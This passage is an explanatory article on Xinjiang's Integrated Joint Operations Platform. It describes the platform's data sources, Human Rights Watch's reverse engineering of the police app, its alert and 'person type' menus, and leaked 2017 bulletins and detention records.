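# The Integrated Joint Operations Platform: Xinjiang's system for flagging people for investigation and detention

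## What the platform is and where its data come from

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP, 一体化联合作战平台) is a data system that police use in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where some 13 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims live. It gathers records on the region's residents, including checkpoint scans, bank details and electricity readings, and links them to each person's national identity card number. When the records show something irregular, the system sends an alert, or flag, to police officers and other officials, who must investigate the person and report back. A flag is not a charge or a finding of guilt, but officials have sent many flagged people to political education camps, which hold inmates without charge or trial. Most of the evidence about the platform dates from 2016 to 2019, though *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a study of Chinese data centres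 by the US research group C4ADS, still describes it in the present tense.

### The campaign it serves

In July 2009 deadly riots broke out in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the government responded with more surveillance and more police. Further violence followed in 2013 and 2014: a car attack at Tiananmen in Beijing, an attack at a railway station in Kunming, in south-western China, and a bombing at an Urumqi market. The government called these attacks terrorism and blamed some of the violence on foreign groups. Human Rights Watch says in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the extent of such groups' involvement is unclear because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region.

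In May 2014 the government launched the Strike Hard Campaign, officially against violent terrorism, though its own figures suggest the campaign was broader. A 2019 government White Paper counts 12,995 terrorists arrested since 2014 and 30,645 people punished for "illegal religious activities". The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), quotes both numbers in its assessment of Xinjiang. It also describes a list of 75 signs of religious extremism that local authorities reportedly began handing out in December 2014. The signs included wearing a big beard as a young or middle-aged man and suddenly giving up alcohol and cigarettes.

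Chen Quanguo became Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, its most powerful post, in August 2016. He came from Tibet and brought with him the "convenience police station", a small street-corner post; Xinjiang later had more than 7,000 of them. The regional police began advertising for IJOP equipment the same month, and mass internment followed. Human Rights Watch, citing "credible estimates", wrote in 2019 that the camps held up to one million people. The government calls the camps vocational education and training centres, and told a UN committee in 2018 that they were for people who had committed "minor offences".

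### Policing led by data

For decades the Chinese state kept track of people through their work unit, a secret personal file and the hukou, the household registration that ties each person to a home area. These tools became much less effective after 1979, when people began to move around the country for work. The police also managed information poorly. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) explains that in the 1980s and 1990s each department of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, treated information as its own property. Departments threw away information they could not use themselves, or withheld it in case a rival benefited.

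The ministry responded with the Golden Shield Project, a programme to digitise the police and connect their records nationwide. Human Rights Watch dates its launch to around 2000 and Schwarck to 2003. It was meant to provide a police-wide network, platforms to consolidate the information, and command centres to analyse it. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Adaptive Approach to the Information Counter-Revolution* reports that by the start of the project's third phase, the ministry was already linking its databases on border crossings, bank records and mobile phone activity. The ministry was therefore already pooling records on individuals before the IJOP existed.

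A way of using the records came from Britain, where police forces had pioneered "intelligence-led policing" in the 1990s. The Chinese ministry began to adopt it in 2003. Schwarck describes it as a theory of management that works as a loop. Officers gather information, analysts assess it, commanders use the assessment to decide where to send people, and what those people find is added to the information for the next round. The IJOP partly automates the middle of this loop. The platform sends out names, and the officials who receive them supply the next round of data.

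The platform takes its name from "integrated joint operations", a doctrine of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, in which a single computer network connects command, communications, surveillance and reconnaissance. The companies that supplied the platform and its app belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 CETC announced a government contract for a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

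Predictive policing means using data to estimate where crime will happen, or who will commit it, so that the police can act beforehand. Police forces in other countries have often applied it to places, sending patrols to streets where a model predicts burglaries. In Xinjiang, police use it to pick out individuals. A police researcher explained the idea to the Chinese press in October 2016 while discussing a big-data platform in Jiashi County. The article did not name the platform, which may or may not have been the IJOP. He said that if someone who normally buys 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly buys 15, officers check what it is for, and if all is well they record that and lower the alert level. This example hardly counts as prediction, because the system detects a change in routine without estimating how likely a crime is, and an officer has to decide what the change means.

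### How the platform came to light

Human Rights Watch first reported on the IJOP in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. Its researchers used procurement notices, official reports, state media, and interviews with people who had seen the system or been affected by it.

A procurement notice is a public invitation to companies to bid for a government order. ChinaFile, an online magazine, notes that many include long addenda in which officials explain what they want the equipment to do. The notices are good evidence of what the police meant to buy, but much weaker evidence that the equipment worked. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 notices from across China, called the coordination of the country's surveillance devices "partial at best".

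One man told Human Rights Watch that he had repeatedly seen the IJOP on computers in a neighbourhood committee office. It listed every Uyghur in the district by name, with their occupation, family ties, passport history and a status of trusted, not trusted, detained or in political education. Two interviewees said they had watched the system produce lists of names for the police to round up. According to official reports, officials were supposed to act on the platform's leads the same day. Kashgar Prefecture, in southern Xinjiang, seems to have been among the first areas where the system was complete and in regular use. The Xinjiang police have also credited it with ordinary detective work. The two cases they publicised involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

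Human Rights Watch then obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and had a security company reverse engineer it. The app's code revealed further sources of data. The code shows which information the designers included fields for, but it contains no real person's file, and Human Rights Watch never connected to the IJOP's servers.

### Cameras, checkpoints and phones

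The platform uses identity card numbers to link its data to individuals. Chinese rules require people to register vehicles, phones and much else under their real identity, so a number plate or a phone's serial number can be traced to a named person and their card. Xinjiang residents have to show that card more often than people elsewhere in China, even to buy a knife.

Cameras are one source, according to the procurement notices. Some have facial recognition, and some use infrared to see in the dark. The police placed some at sites they consider sensitive, which Human Rights Watch lists as entertainment venues, supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures.

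The notices also mention wifi sniffers, which log the identifying code, called a MAC address, of each device within range. A phone or laptop sends out this code when its wifi is switched on. The owner does not have to connect to anything and has no way of noticing.

The IJOP receives number plates and identity card numbers from checkpoints and from the entry systems of gated housing estates and schools. According to the notices, it also sends vehicle checkpoints "predictive warnings" in real time, so that officers know whom to stop.

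Some checkpoints have a gate called a "three-dimensional portrait and integrated data door". While people walk through and have their face or card checked, the gate also reads the MAC address and IMEI (the handset's serial number) of any phone they are carrying, without their knowledge. The evidence for these doors is better than for most of the equipment. They appear in a procurement document from the city of Hotan, a screen in the police app refers to them, and a visitor photographed one in 2018 at the entrance to a mosque in Urumqi. Human Rights Watch suggests that the platform may use them to detect when someone is using a phone registered to another person.

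The police also search phones directly. A man who left Xinjiang in 2017 described officers at a traffic stop plugging a cable into his iPhone and handing it back five minutes later. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes leaked Urumqi police files in which the search device is called an "anti-terrorism sword". It copies contacts and text messages and compares pictures, recordings and documents with a list of forbidden items. The results go into the IJOP. In a single week in 2018, the police used it on 2,057 people in one Urumqi neighbourhood of about 30,000, and ran facial recognition on 935. Residents complained of having their phones checked three times in a night.

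### Petrol, electricity and parcels

The app's code is the main evidence that the platform tracks household routines. Petrol stations are the clearest case because the rule requiring them to collect the data is public. Since July 2016, equipment at station entrances has read each arriving car's number plate, and drivers have had to swipe an identity card before filling up. One screen in the app alerts officials when the buyer is not the car's registered owner, and shows when and how often the car has visited petrol stations. Human Rights Watch infers from this that the stations' records reach the IJOP.

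The app has an alert that gives the dates of unusual electricity consumption and the meter reading, so the platform appears to draw on a database of household use. In 2017, researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police published an article on using patterns of electricity consumption to assess how much of a threat a person poses. The article makes this inference more credible, but it does not establish how many households the database covers.

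The code's entry for parcels has fields for the courier company, the recipient's phone number, whether the person who collected the package was the one named on it, an X-ray image, and photographs of the package before and after opening. Human Rights Watch presumes that a separate system collects this information and passes it to the platform, but no outsider has seen that system.

Files that the state already held make up another source. Official reports mention vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal records.

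### Home visits

Officials collect much of the data by questioning people at their homes. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit households under a programme known by the acronym *fanghuiju*. According to official reports, visits range from daily to once every two months, depending on whether the authorities consider a family politically untrustworthy. Under a second programme, "Becoming Family", officials stay in Turkic Muslims' homes. OHCHR reports that in December 2017 this programme sent more than a million officials to live for a week in mostly rural households.

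The visitors enter the answers on their phones. There are at least two apps besides the IJOP app, one for home visits and one for information on migrant workers. Human Rights Watch has seen neither, but according to local government reports, data from both go to the IJOP.

A businessman from Urumqi gave Human Rights Watch a form he had to complete for the platform in 2017. He had to state how many times a day he prayed and at which mosque, whether he had been abroad, in particular to any of 26 "sensitive" countries, and whether he or his relatives had been involved in unrest. He also had to state whether he was Uyghur and whether the IJOP had flagged him before, so any earlier flag became part of the information officials would use to judge him. Another interviewee said officials would report a person for owning many books unless there was an obvious explanation, such as a teaching job.

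### DNA, iris scans and voices

Under the Strike Hard Campaign, the authorities have also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents between the ages of 12 and 65, and voice samples from people applying for passports. The police store these in searchable databases and can link them to a person's identity number. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether or how the IJOP connected to biometric databases. The app its researchers later examined has a field for blood type, but officials fill it in by hand, so it does not show that the platform holds DNA profiles.

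The leaked Urumqi files suggest a closer link between biometric collection and the IJOP. The authorities had always presented "Physicals for All", the programme that collected much of the biometric data, as a public health measure. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who reviewed the files for The Intercept, considers it obvious from them that the programme is part of the policing system. Police convenience stations carried out the examinations, and people who failed to submit their data faced fines. In one report, officers planned to use the IJOP to give returning students a "physical checkup" and to tell the national security team of any "suspicious labels". They probably meant to look the students up in the platform, which would not require it to hold anyone's DNA. C4ADS includes biometric data in the material that platforms such as the IJOP process. The evidence supports this for faces,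 which cameras and checkpoints match every day, but it remains an inference for DNA, irises and voices.

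## The police app that Human Rights Watch took apart

Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, found the IJOP app while looking for information about the platform. Anyone could download it, and in early 2018 she downloaded version 2.1.2.7762, dated 20 November 2017. The app disappeared from app stores that year, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*.

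Good evidence suggests the app is genuine. Every app carries a digital certificate that works as its developer's signature, as Wang explains in Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019). This app's certificate matched that of another app by the same developer, a CETC subsidiary, on a Chinese government website. A person who knew the app also recognised it from screenshots that Human Rights Watch showed him. Local authorities had publicised training sessions on the app, including one in Karakax County in February 2017.

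### Taking it apart

Programmers write an app in readable code, which software converts into a form that phones can run. To reverse engineer an app, analysts recover an approximation of the original code and use it to work out what the app does. Human Rights Watch brought in Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the police app, with money from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) describes ten days of work in late November 2018. The team altered the app so they could open its screens one at a time, and made an English version.

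The analysts had no username or password and never contacted the platform's servers, partly to avoid alerting the people who ran them. The forms they saw were therefore empty. Some screens stayed blank or crashed because the app expected a logged-in user. One of these was for a mission to prevent people "returning from abroad". Its code suggests that it flags irregular passports and that an officer needs "Passport Manager" rights to use it. Where a screen failed, the analysts listed the fields in its code, which sometimes revealed data that the screen didn't show. For example, the form for questioning people about long stays abroad also sends the officer's identity and location to the server.

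Cure53's analysts could not read Chinese and Wang could not read code, so they depended on each other to interpret the names in the app's code. Several forms are labelled "radio", and Cure53 took this to mean that the police were tracking car radios. Wang suspected that "radio" stood for a Chinese term meaning "matched" or "picked". She was probably right. Cure53 lists the fields of the "radio car" form as the driver's identity number, whether the driver is also the owner, contraband, and the need for a second check. These are the fields of a form for vehicles that the platform has matched at a checkpoint.

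Cure53 graded its 24 findings by how certain it was that they pointed to a human rights violation. The introduction to its report counts four as proven, but the headings mark three "Proven", one "Evident", fifteen "Assumed" and five "Unclear". The three marked "Proven" are a form that records blood type and political views, the alerts about electricity, and a way for officers to report tools that could be used to make explosives. Most of the other alerts, including those for lost phones and long trips abroad, are marked "Assumed", meaning that there were indications of a violation but the wider context was unknown. The grades reflect uncertainty about the violations, while the existence of the forms is not in doubt. Cure53 used the European Convention on Human Rights as its standard, although China is not a party to it, and said that the final legal judgment was not its to make.

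Cure53 could not confirm some suspicions about the app. The app contained code that appeared to check book titles, but no part of the app used it. Cure53 also could not find the list of 26 "sensitive" countries, though the app might store it as number codes.

### What officials use it for

One of the app's three main functions is collecting data. An official first picks the setting from a menu: a home visit, the street, a political education camp, registration for travel abroad, or a check on someone with a Xinjiang hukou who lives elsewhere in China. Officials with higher access can also choose foreign nationals who have entered the region. The form then has fields for details like height and political affiliation. A second page, which the analysts could not rebuild, covers religion and activities abroad. The code also contains fields named "religious atmosphere" and, roughly, "reason for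 re-education". Cure53 found no screen that used them and thought the central system probably filled them in.

Officials can also file reports on people, vehicles, objects or events they find suspicious. They write a description, give the location and an identifying number, and can attach photographs or recordings.

The centre sends officials investigative missions, each about a person, vehicle or event. The official looks into it and returns a feedback form. The programmers left two invented examples in the code as test data, which give some idea of what they expected a mission to contain. One concerns a man who has "repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations" and displays strong religiousness. In the other, an officer is told to find out whether a man with a Uyghur-sounding name still lives in Urumqi, and to look into his family.

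Officials can search for people by name, identity number, address or household utility number, and can open someone's "full profile" if a superior approves. The app also logs nearby wifi networks and their locations, possibly to map them, though neither Cure53 nor Human Rights Watch could establish the purpose.

The app also monitors the officials who use it. A screen titled "my score" rates an official's progress on IJOP tasks, and one titled "leader supervision" lets superiors follow their subordinates' work. The app records an officer's GPS position with each submission. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were "tired and reddened". During the Strike Hard Campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, so officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason not to fall behind. An official who cleared a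 flagged person presumably took a greater risk than one who passed the case to the police.

### A tank of petrol

Suppose a man borrows his brother's car and stops for petrol. Equipment at the entrance reads the number plate, and he swipes his identity card. The platform compares the card with the car's registration, finds that the car is registered to someone else, and sends a nearby official an alert for a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle".

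The official has to find out why the two do not match and choose a reason from a menu. The screen would not load, so Human Rights Watch (2019) recovered the menu's options from the code: "borrowed", "bought/sold", "rental", "hired", "other" and a blank setting. The official picks "borrowed" and must then say whether the incident is suspicious and needs further investigation.

If the official answers no, the matter presumably ends there. If he answers yes, it goes to the police, and the app doesn't show what they do next. The menu does little to help him decide, because "Borrowed" is the true answer for most people who drive a relative's car and also the obvious lie for anyone with something to hide. The outcome therefore depends on the official's impression of the man.

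### The other alerts

Several alerts work in the same way. A phone, vehicle or identity card goes "off-grid" when the platform loses track of it, and people also trigger alerts by using an identity card or phone registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch gives the reasons an official can enter:

| Alert | Reasons on the menu |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | New household electronics; renovation; is a farmer; cutting tools or other equipment with no reasonable domestic use; no explanation; other |
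| Vehicle "off-grid" | Outside Xinjiang; unused; under repair; beyond use; lent; sold, with or without a transfer of registration; other |
| Identity card "off-grid" | Working elsewhere; at school; on a tour; in hospital; moved hukou; left the country; left Xinjiang; in criminal detention; in political education; whereabouts unclear; other |
| Someone else's identity card | Account not yet cancelled; lent; lost; other |
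| Someone else's phone | Lent; account opened without the person's permission; other |

The menu for vehicles and phones includes an option for having left Xinjiang, which Human Rights Watch points out would be unnecessary if the platform were connected to police systems elsewhere in China. Similarly, an official can enter "political education" as the reason an identity card is no longer being used, which suggests that the platform did not always have records of people the authorities had detained.

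Other alerts concern people's movements. When someone moves into or out of a hukou area, officials receive a record of the person's "trajectory" and have to ask when and why they moved. They also take the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of people connected to whoever moved. Someone who stays abroad too long is classed as an "overdue" person. The official questions that person or their relatives about the trip, lists their contacts abroad and decides whether their activities there are suspicious. If the traveller is present, the official also checks their phone for VPNs (software that can get round internet censorship), "harmful" web addresses, violent terrorist recordings, and software that few people use.

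A separate list names 51 internet tools. Most are foreign messaging services, including WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram, Skype and Apple's iMessage, and the rest are mainly VPNs. Officials record which of them a person uses, with the account number. A related crackdown, code-named "913", targets people with forbidden software or content on their phones. Its alerts include the phone's serial number and the mast it connects to, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how the platform found these people. A woman the organization calls Inzhu said officers found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during a visit to Xinjiang. He told them it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad, and she sent him the receipt to prove it. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a political education camp.

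Personal ties can be enough to get someone flagged. One alert covers the "four associations", which are links to the clues of a case, someone on the run, someone abroad, and someone the authorities are especially watching. Cure53 found fields in this alert for the number of contacts, their duration and shared flights, so the platform probably measured some ties by calls and journeys. Another set of alerts covers people related to someone who cannot be reached, who left the country three days ago, or who has opened a new phone account.

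### The 36 "person types"

The code also contains a list of 36 types of people for special attention. An official chooses from it when collecting data on the street, in a camp or from people registering to travel abroad. By subject, the types in Human Rights Watch's translation are:

| Subject | Types |
|---|---|
| Security record (6) | Former security prisoners and their families; people released after serving a sentence for the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families; people who have been through political education; people serving a converted Strike Hard sentence in the community; relatives of people sentenced to death, shot dead or killed by their own explosives; people in categories 3, 4 and 5 of the national police's National Security Unit |
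| Religion (5) | Unofficial imams; people who went on Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, without state permission; followers of the "Six Lines", and their followers; people who spread or receive "Wahhabism"; people who collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Movement (8) | Returned from abroad; suddenly back in their home town after a long absence; sold everything and moved for no apparent reason; registered to travel abroad; did not mention having a passport; "off-grid" since the start of 2016 without telling visiting officials; moved out of an area; moved into an area |
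| Household and habits (9) | Stopped using a smartphone; avoids neighbours and seldom uses the front door; abnormal electricity use; abnormal electricity use flagged by the IJOP; too many children; knows welding and how to make explosives; refuses state benefits or skips official activities; no meter number in the home-visit data; household size differs from the number reported |
| Mismatched identity (3) | Person and identity card; person and phone; person and car |
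| Ties (4) | The "four associations" |
| Remainder (1) | Other |

Wang had to ask a contact in Xinjiang what the "Six Lines" were, and the contact said they were religious scholars whom the authorities consider a threat. Only five of the types directly concern religious practice, and most of the others are not specific to Muslims. Human Rights Watch concludes that the platform gathers data on everyone in Xinjiang. The missing meter number is an odd entry because it may only mean that a visiting official left a box empty.

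### Orders at the checkpoint

The platform can also pick people out at checkpoints by their ID card, face or phone's identifying codes. The app's code contains three possible instructions for a "matched" person: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

Human Rights Watch wanted to know whether headquarters or the officer on the spot chose the instruction. Cure53 found signs that headquarters does, though officers might be able to edit it. The code Cure53 prints supports this. When the section for immediate arrest is showing and the officer has not ticked its box, the form displays a message to select "arrested", so he seems to be confirming an order he has already received.

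Former residents' accounts fit this picture. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after several weeks in police detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre, and officers took him to a police station. They told him to avoid public places and said "they update the list every day". Another former detainee, Nur, said his relatives' cards had set off checkpoint machines ever since he was detained. Human Rights Watch describes the result as a series of virtual fences, which confine some people to their homes or their hukou area and stop others only at the national border. The interviews do not show which rule or official put anyone on a list.

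### How much of this is artificial intelligence

Judging by the app, much of the platform appears to run on conditional statements, such as an instruction to investigate if the driver is not the vehicle's registered owner. Chinese authorities have called their systems "sophisticated" and said that they target terrorists "with precision", but Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform "may not be as sophisticated as authorities have publicly advertised", and Wang called it "crude and labor-intensive". In the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* (2020), she describes predictive policing platforms as a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

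The app is only the part of the system that runs on officials' phones. Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box" and says it is unclear how far that system uses big-data algorithms. A machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, could be choosing names on the servers without leaving a trace in the app's code or changing the alert and menu that officials see. Flagging a mismatched car doesn't require such a model. It is less clear whether flagging "unusual" electricity use does, because somebody has to define what is usual, and an alert would look the same whether it came from a fixed threshold or a statistical model.

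James Mulvenon gave a very different description to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, a network of reporters that published leaked Chinese documents in November 2019. He called the IJOP a "cybernetic brain", a command system built on machine learning in which software replaces human judgment. Mulvenon worked for SOS International, a contractor to US intelligence agencies, and is an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents. He had checked the leaked papers, which include four police bulletins on the platform's daily use. They are good evidence that the platform produced long lists of names, but not of how it produced them, and the consortium refers to an "as-yet-unknown algorithm". Nothing in its account suggests that Mulvenon had seen the software.

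The IJOP certainly used some machine learning, since modern face recognition depends on it and the app displays how closely two photographs match. In 2017, CETC also set up a laboratory in Urumqi with police researchers. The laboratory's list of research topics suggests an interest in predicting behaviour from phone and checkpoint data, but it does not show that the IJOP could do this.

The app contradicts Mulvenon's description of the role of human judgment, and it is better evidence. At each step of a mission, an official asks questions, picks a reason and decides whether to involve the police. It is less certain how freely officials made these decisions, given the scores, the workload and the danger of seeming disloyal. If officials don't dare to overrule it, a simple list of rules can have much the same effect as a clever algorithm.

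### Lawful acts, and Chinese law

Human Rights Watch argues that many of the triggers, perhaps most, have no clear relationship to terrorism or extremism. It found the word "terrorism" on only one page of the app, the feedback form for operation 913, although its account of the phone check for "overdue" travellers also includes terrorist recordings. Other exceptions are the listed type for relatives of people who blew themselves up and the option for officers to report equipment for making explosives. Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that some Uyghurs have joined armed groups in Syria, which helps explain the interest in people returning from abroad.

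Lawful behaviour, such as buying fertiliser, can be an early warning sign, as a defender of the platform could argue. But such signs are useful only if they separate dangerous people from everyone else, and nobody has published evidence that the platform's signs do. Even a good test would flag many innocent people. Suppose the government's figure of 12,995 terrorists arrested since 2014 is accurate, and that a set of signs caught every one of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims. It would flag about 650,000 innocent people, or fifty for each terrorist. An innocent person might accept a short conversation about a borrowed car for the sake of safety, but would have much more reason to object if that conversation could lead to detention in a camp.

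Human Rights Watch argues that "many—perhaps all" of the surveillance practices appear to break China's own law. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, police may take biological samples from suspects and victims in a criminal investigation, and must show a warrant when they search someone. Former residents said officers had demanded their phones without one. The law also lets police track suspects in specific cases, a much narrower power than keeping a watch list that covers people who have moved house. Wang adds that police have no general power to monitor electricity use. No Chinese law defines an "overdue" traveller or says how long a person may stay abroad.

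Human Rights Watch says that using WhatsApp or a VPN is not a crime either. But the authorities had been tightening their control of VPNs, and the organization's notes cite a news report about a user who was fined. A few of the other triggers do involve breaking rules, such as having more children than the state allowed or going on Hajj without permission.

The government has some legal basis for the platform. The State Security Law gives police and security agents broad power to collect intelligence. Xinjiang's rules for implementing the Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since August 2016, require delivery firms, phone and internet companies, banks, hostels, long-distance buses and car rental firms to register customers under their real names. Human Rights Watch does not list petrol stations among these businesses. Article 40 of the constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but makes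 exceptions for state security and criminal investigation. A Chinese official could try to justify much of the platform under these provisions, particularly because the legal definitions of terrorism and extremism are so broad.

Human Rights Watch responds that such open-ended powers themselves violate international standards, which require surveillance to be necessary, proportionate and subject to independent oversight. It takes these standards from the right to privacy in a UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China put its signature to the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it. Chinese courts have done little to settle the question. People have occasionally sued the police for unlawfully collecting their biometric data, with unclear results. Residents of Xinjiang have no formal way to find out what the IJOP holds about them.

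## What leaked records show about flags and detentions

The app's code shows how officials were supposed to handle a flag, but it contains no real cases. Leaked records fill part of that gap. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the first of these, the China Cables. They include a November 2017 manual for running the camps and the four police bulletins from June 2017, which are marked secret and numbered 2, 9, 14 and 20.

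The eleven pages of bulletins came from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, a Communist Party body directing the crackdown. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, handwrote a note at the top of each bulletin telling staff to forward it to the local Party officials in charge of security.

### Where the bulletins came from

The papers reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, according to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*. James Mulvenon, who called the IJOP a "cybernetic brain", said the papers "adhere 100%" to the templates of the classified Chinese documents he had seen. Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, also judged them genuine, as did intelligence sources whom ICIJ does not name. Two people who said they had seen Zhu's signature before were certain that the signature in the papers was his.

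China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that no such orders existed. It also said that trainees could go home regularly and that Xinjiang had had no terrorist incident for three years. It did not dispute any specific figure. The case that the bulletins are authentic is weakened by its partial reliance on unnamed people. But two later leaks, a list of detainees and a software company's emails, reached journalists by other routes and are consistent with the procedure in the bulletins, so a forgery is unlikely.

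The bulletins call internment "education and training", but the camp manual requires staff to double-lock the dormitory doors, prevent escapes and keep people for at least a year.

### One week in southern Xinjiang

Bulletin No. 14, dated 25 June 2017, is the only one of the four that gives results. From 19 to 25 June, the platform sent local governments in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to the camps and criminally detained 706 (3 per cent). They put 2,096 (9 per cent) under preventive surveillance. The English translation describes another 5,508 (23 per cent) as "temporarily unable to be detained".

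These groups add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 people with no recorded outcome. The prefectures' own totals come to 24,612, which is 200 too many, and the local breakdown of people under surveillance seems to repeat two numbers from the next list by mistake. In Kashgar, however, the 11,165 people in camps, 1,033 under surveillance and 4,156 "temporarily unable to be detained" account for all 16,354 who were flagged, which leaves nobody whom officials could have checked and simply let go. The missing 419 must therefore come from the other three prefectures.

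The problems officials reported in the bulletin suggest that most of the 5,508 people "temporarily unable to be detained" were people the authorities had not found or were unsure how to treat. Some had moved away, some had phones or identity cards that belonged to someone else, and some were dead but other people were still using their documents. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that almost everyone the system identified "was deemed to be worthy of detention or internment". That is a fair reading of the translation, but if the Chinese phrase only means "not detained for now", the group could include people whom officials saw no reason to hold.

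The prefectures differed greatly in how many flagged people they detained:

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | "Temporarily unable to be detained" | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 237 | 92% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 4,156 | 68% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 290 | 58% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 825 | 32% |

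(The translation assigns the 825 to Kashgar, but Kashgar's figures add up only if the 825 belong to Kizilsu.) The gap narrows if we leave out the people whom officials could not detain, but Hotan still detained 99 per cent of the rest and Kizilsu about half. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in the two places. If not, local officials treated similar flags very differently.

### What the percentages measure

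The 67 per cent detention rate is the share of flagged people whom officials detained, not a measure of the platform's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would have required an independent check of which flagged people were dangerous, and the bulletin does not describe one.

The procedure also made a high detention rate likely. The system flagged people to officials with tags that labelled whatever it had found suspicious about them. The command told prefectures to choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and "prevention and control" according to the "harmful weights" of a person's tags. It called for harsher treatment of people who had several tags or belonged to a group whose members had many. Because the flags were part of the reason for the detentions, the detentions can't serve as evidence that the flags were correct.

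This week's rate is not a reliable basis for a yearly total, even though 52 weeks at that rate would put about 816,000 people in camps, close to the common estimate of a million. The week was probably not typical. It began with a senior official, on a visit to Kizilsu, calling for the region to push data to the prefectures "actively and quantitatively", so the list may have included names that had built up over months. The same person could also be flagged again later. The four prefectures do not represent the whole region, and the pace changed. According to The Intercept, Urumqi police files from after the first wave of detentions in 2017 show that officers had more and more difficulty finding people to detain.

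A flag could have consequences even when the police found nothing. In 2018 the IJOP sent officers in one Urumqi precinct an order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel to Yunnan, in south-western China. The group had over 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners. The officers picked up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion". They still confiscated his phone, put his household under regular watch and entered a record about him in the police system. According to The Intercept, they did this because of his eldest sister, who had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier.

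### Suspicion that officials could not rule out

The other three bulletins contain lists and orders but no results. Bulletin No. 20 (2017) concerns Zapya, known in Chinese as Kuai Ya, an app that sends files directly between nearby phones without an internet connection. The command said violent extremists were using it to spread recordings. The platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and picked out 40,557 people, about 2 per cent, who had "many harmful tags", including unofficial imams and people associated with them. The bulletin records 32 people as having joined terrorist organisations.

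Officials had three days to investigate all 40,557 people and report back. The bulletin does not record how many of them the authorities detained. Using the app put people in the pool for screening, but they needed some other tag to reach the list. This fits poorly with ICIJ's statement that the platform flagged hundreds of thousands "merely for using certain popular mobile phone apps".

The order sets a very low standard for internment. If officials could not yet "eliminate suspicion", they were to put the person in "concentrated training" and keep checking. An innocent person who had used Zapya and once knew an unofficial imam would have had great difficulty passing this test, because officials had to be satisfied that the suspicion was unfounded.

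Bulletin No. 2 (2017) applies a similar test to people with ties abroad. The platform had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The authorities had confirmed that 75 were in China, including 26 Turkish, 23 Australian and 3 American citizens. If officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to deport those who had given up their Chinese citizenship and intern those who had not.

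A second list named 4,341 people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies or consulates. Anyone still abroad whom officials could not clear was to be arrested on crossing the border, and those already back were to go to the camps. The command also ordered the same screening for people from Xinjiang who replaced their papers at an embassy in future.

Bulletin No. 9 (2017) lists 4,122 people who had each used the same identity card to open and close an account, presumably for a phone or the internet, at least three times since September 2015. It also lists 1,552 people "shut down" under "9.13", a code name that appears in the police app. The command said it had cut communication with people abroad by blocking networks, removing software and adjusting "identification models". It is unclear from that phrase whether the platform used machine learning. Local officials had to review each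 person and report any detentions within three days.

### The reasons on file

The bulletins give totals and almost nothing about individuals, but the Aksu List has details on each detainee. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", names more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu Prefecture and gives when and why each was sent to a camp. About half are women. The detentions date from mid-2016 to late 2018, with well over 100 on the busiest day. Human Rights Watch (2020) received the list from Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, which had obtained it from an anonymous source in Xinjiang.

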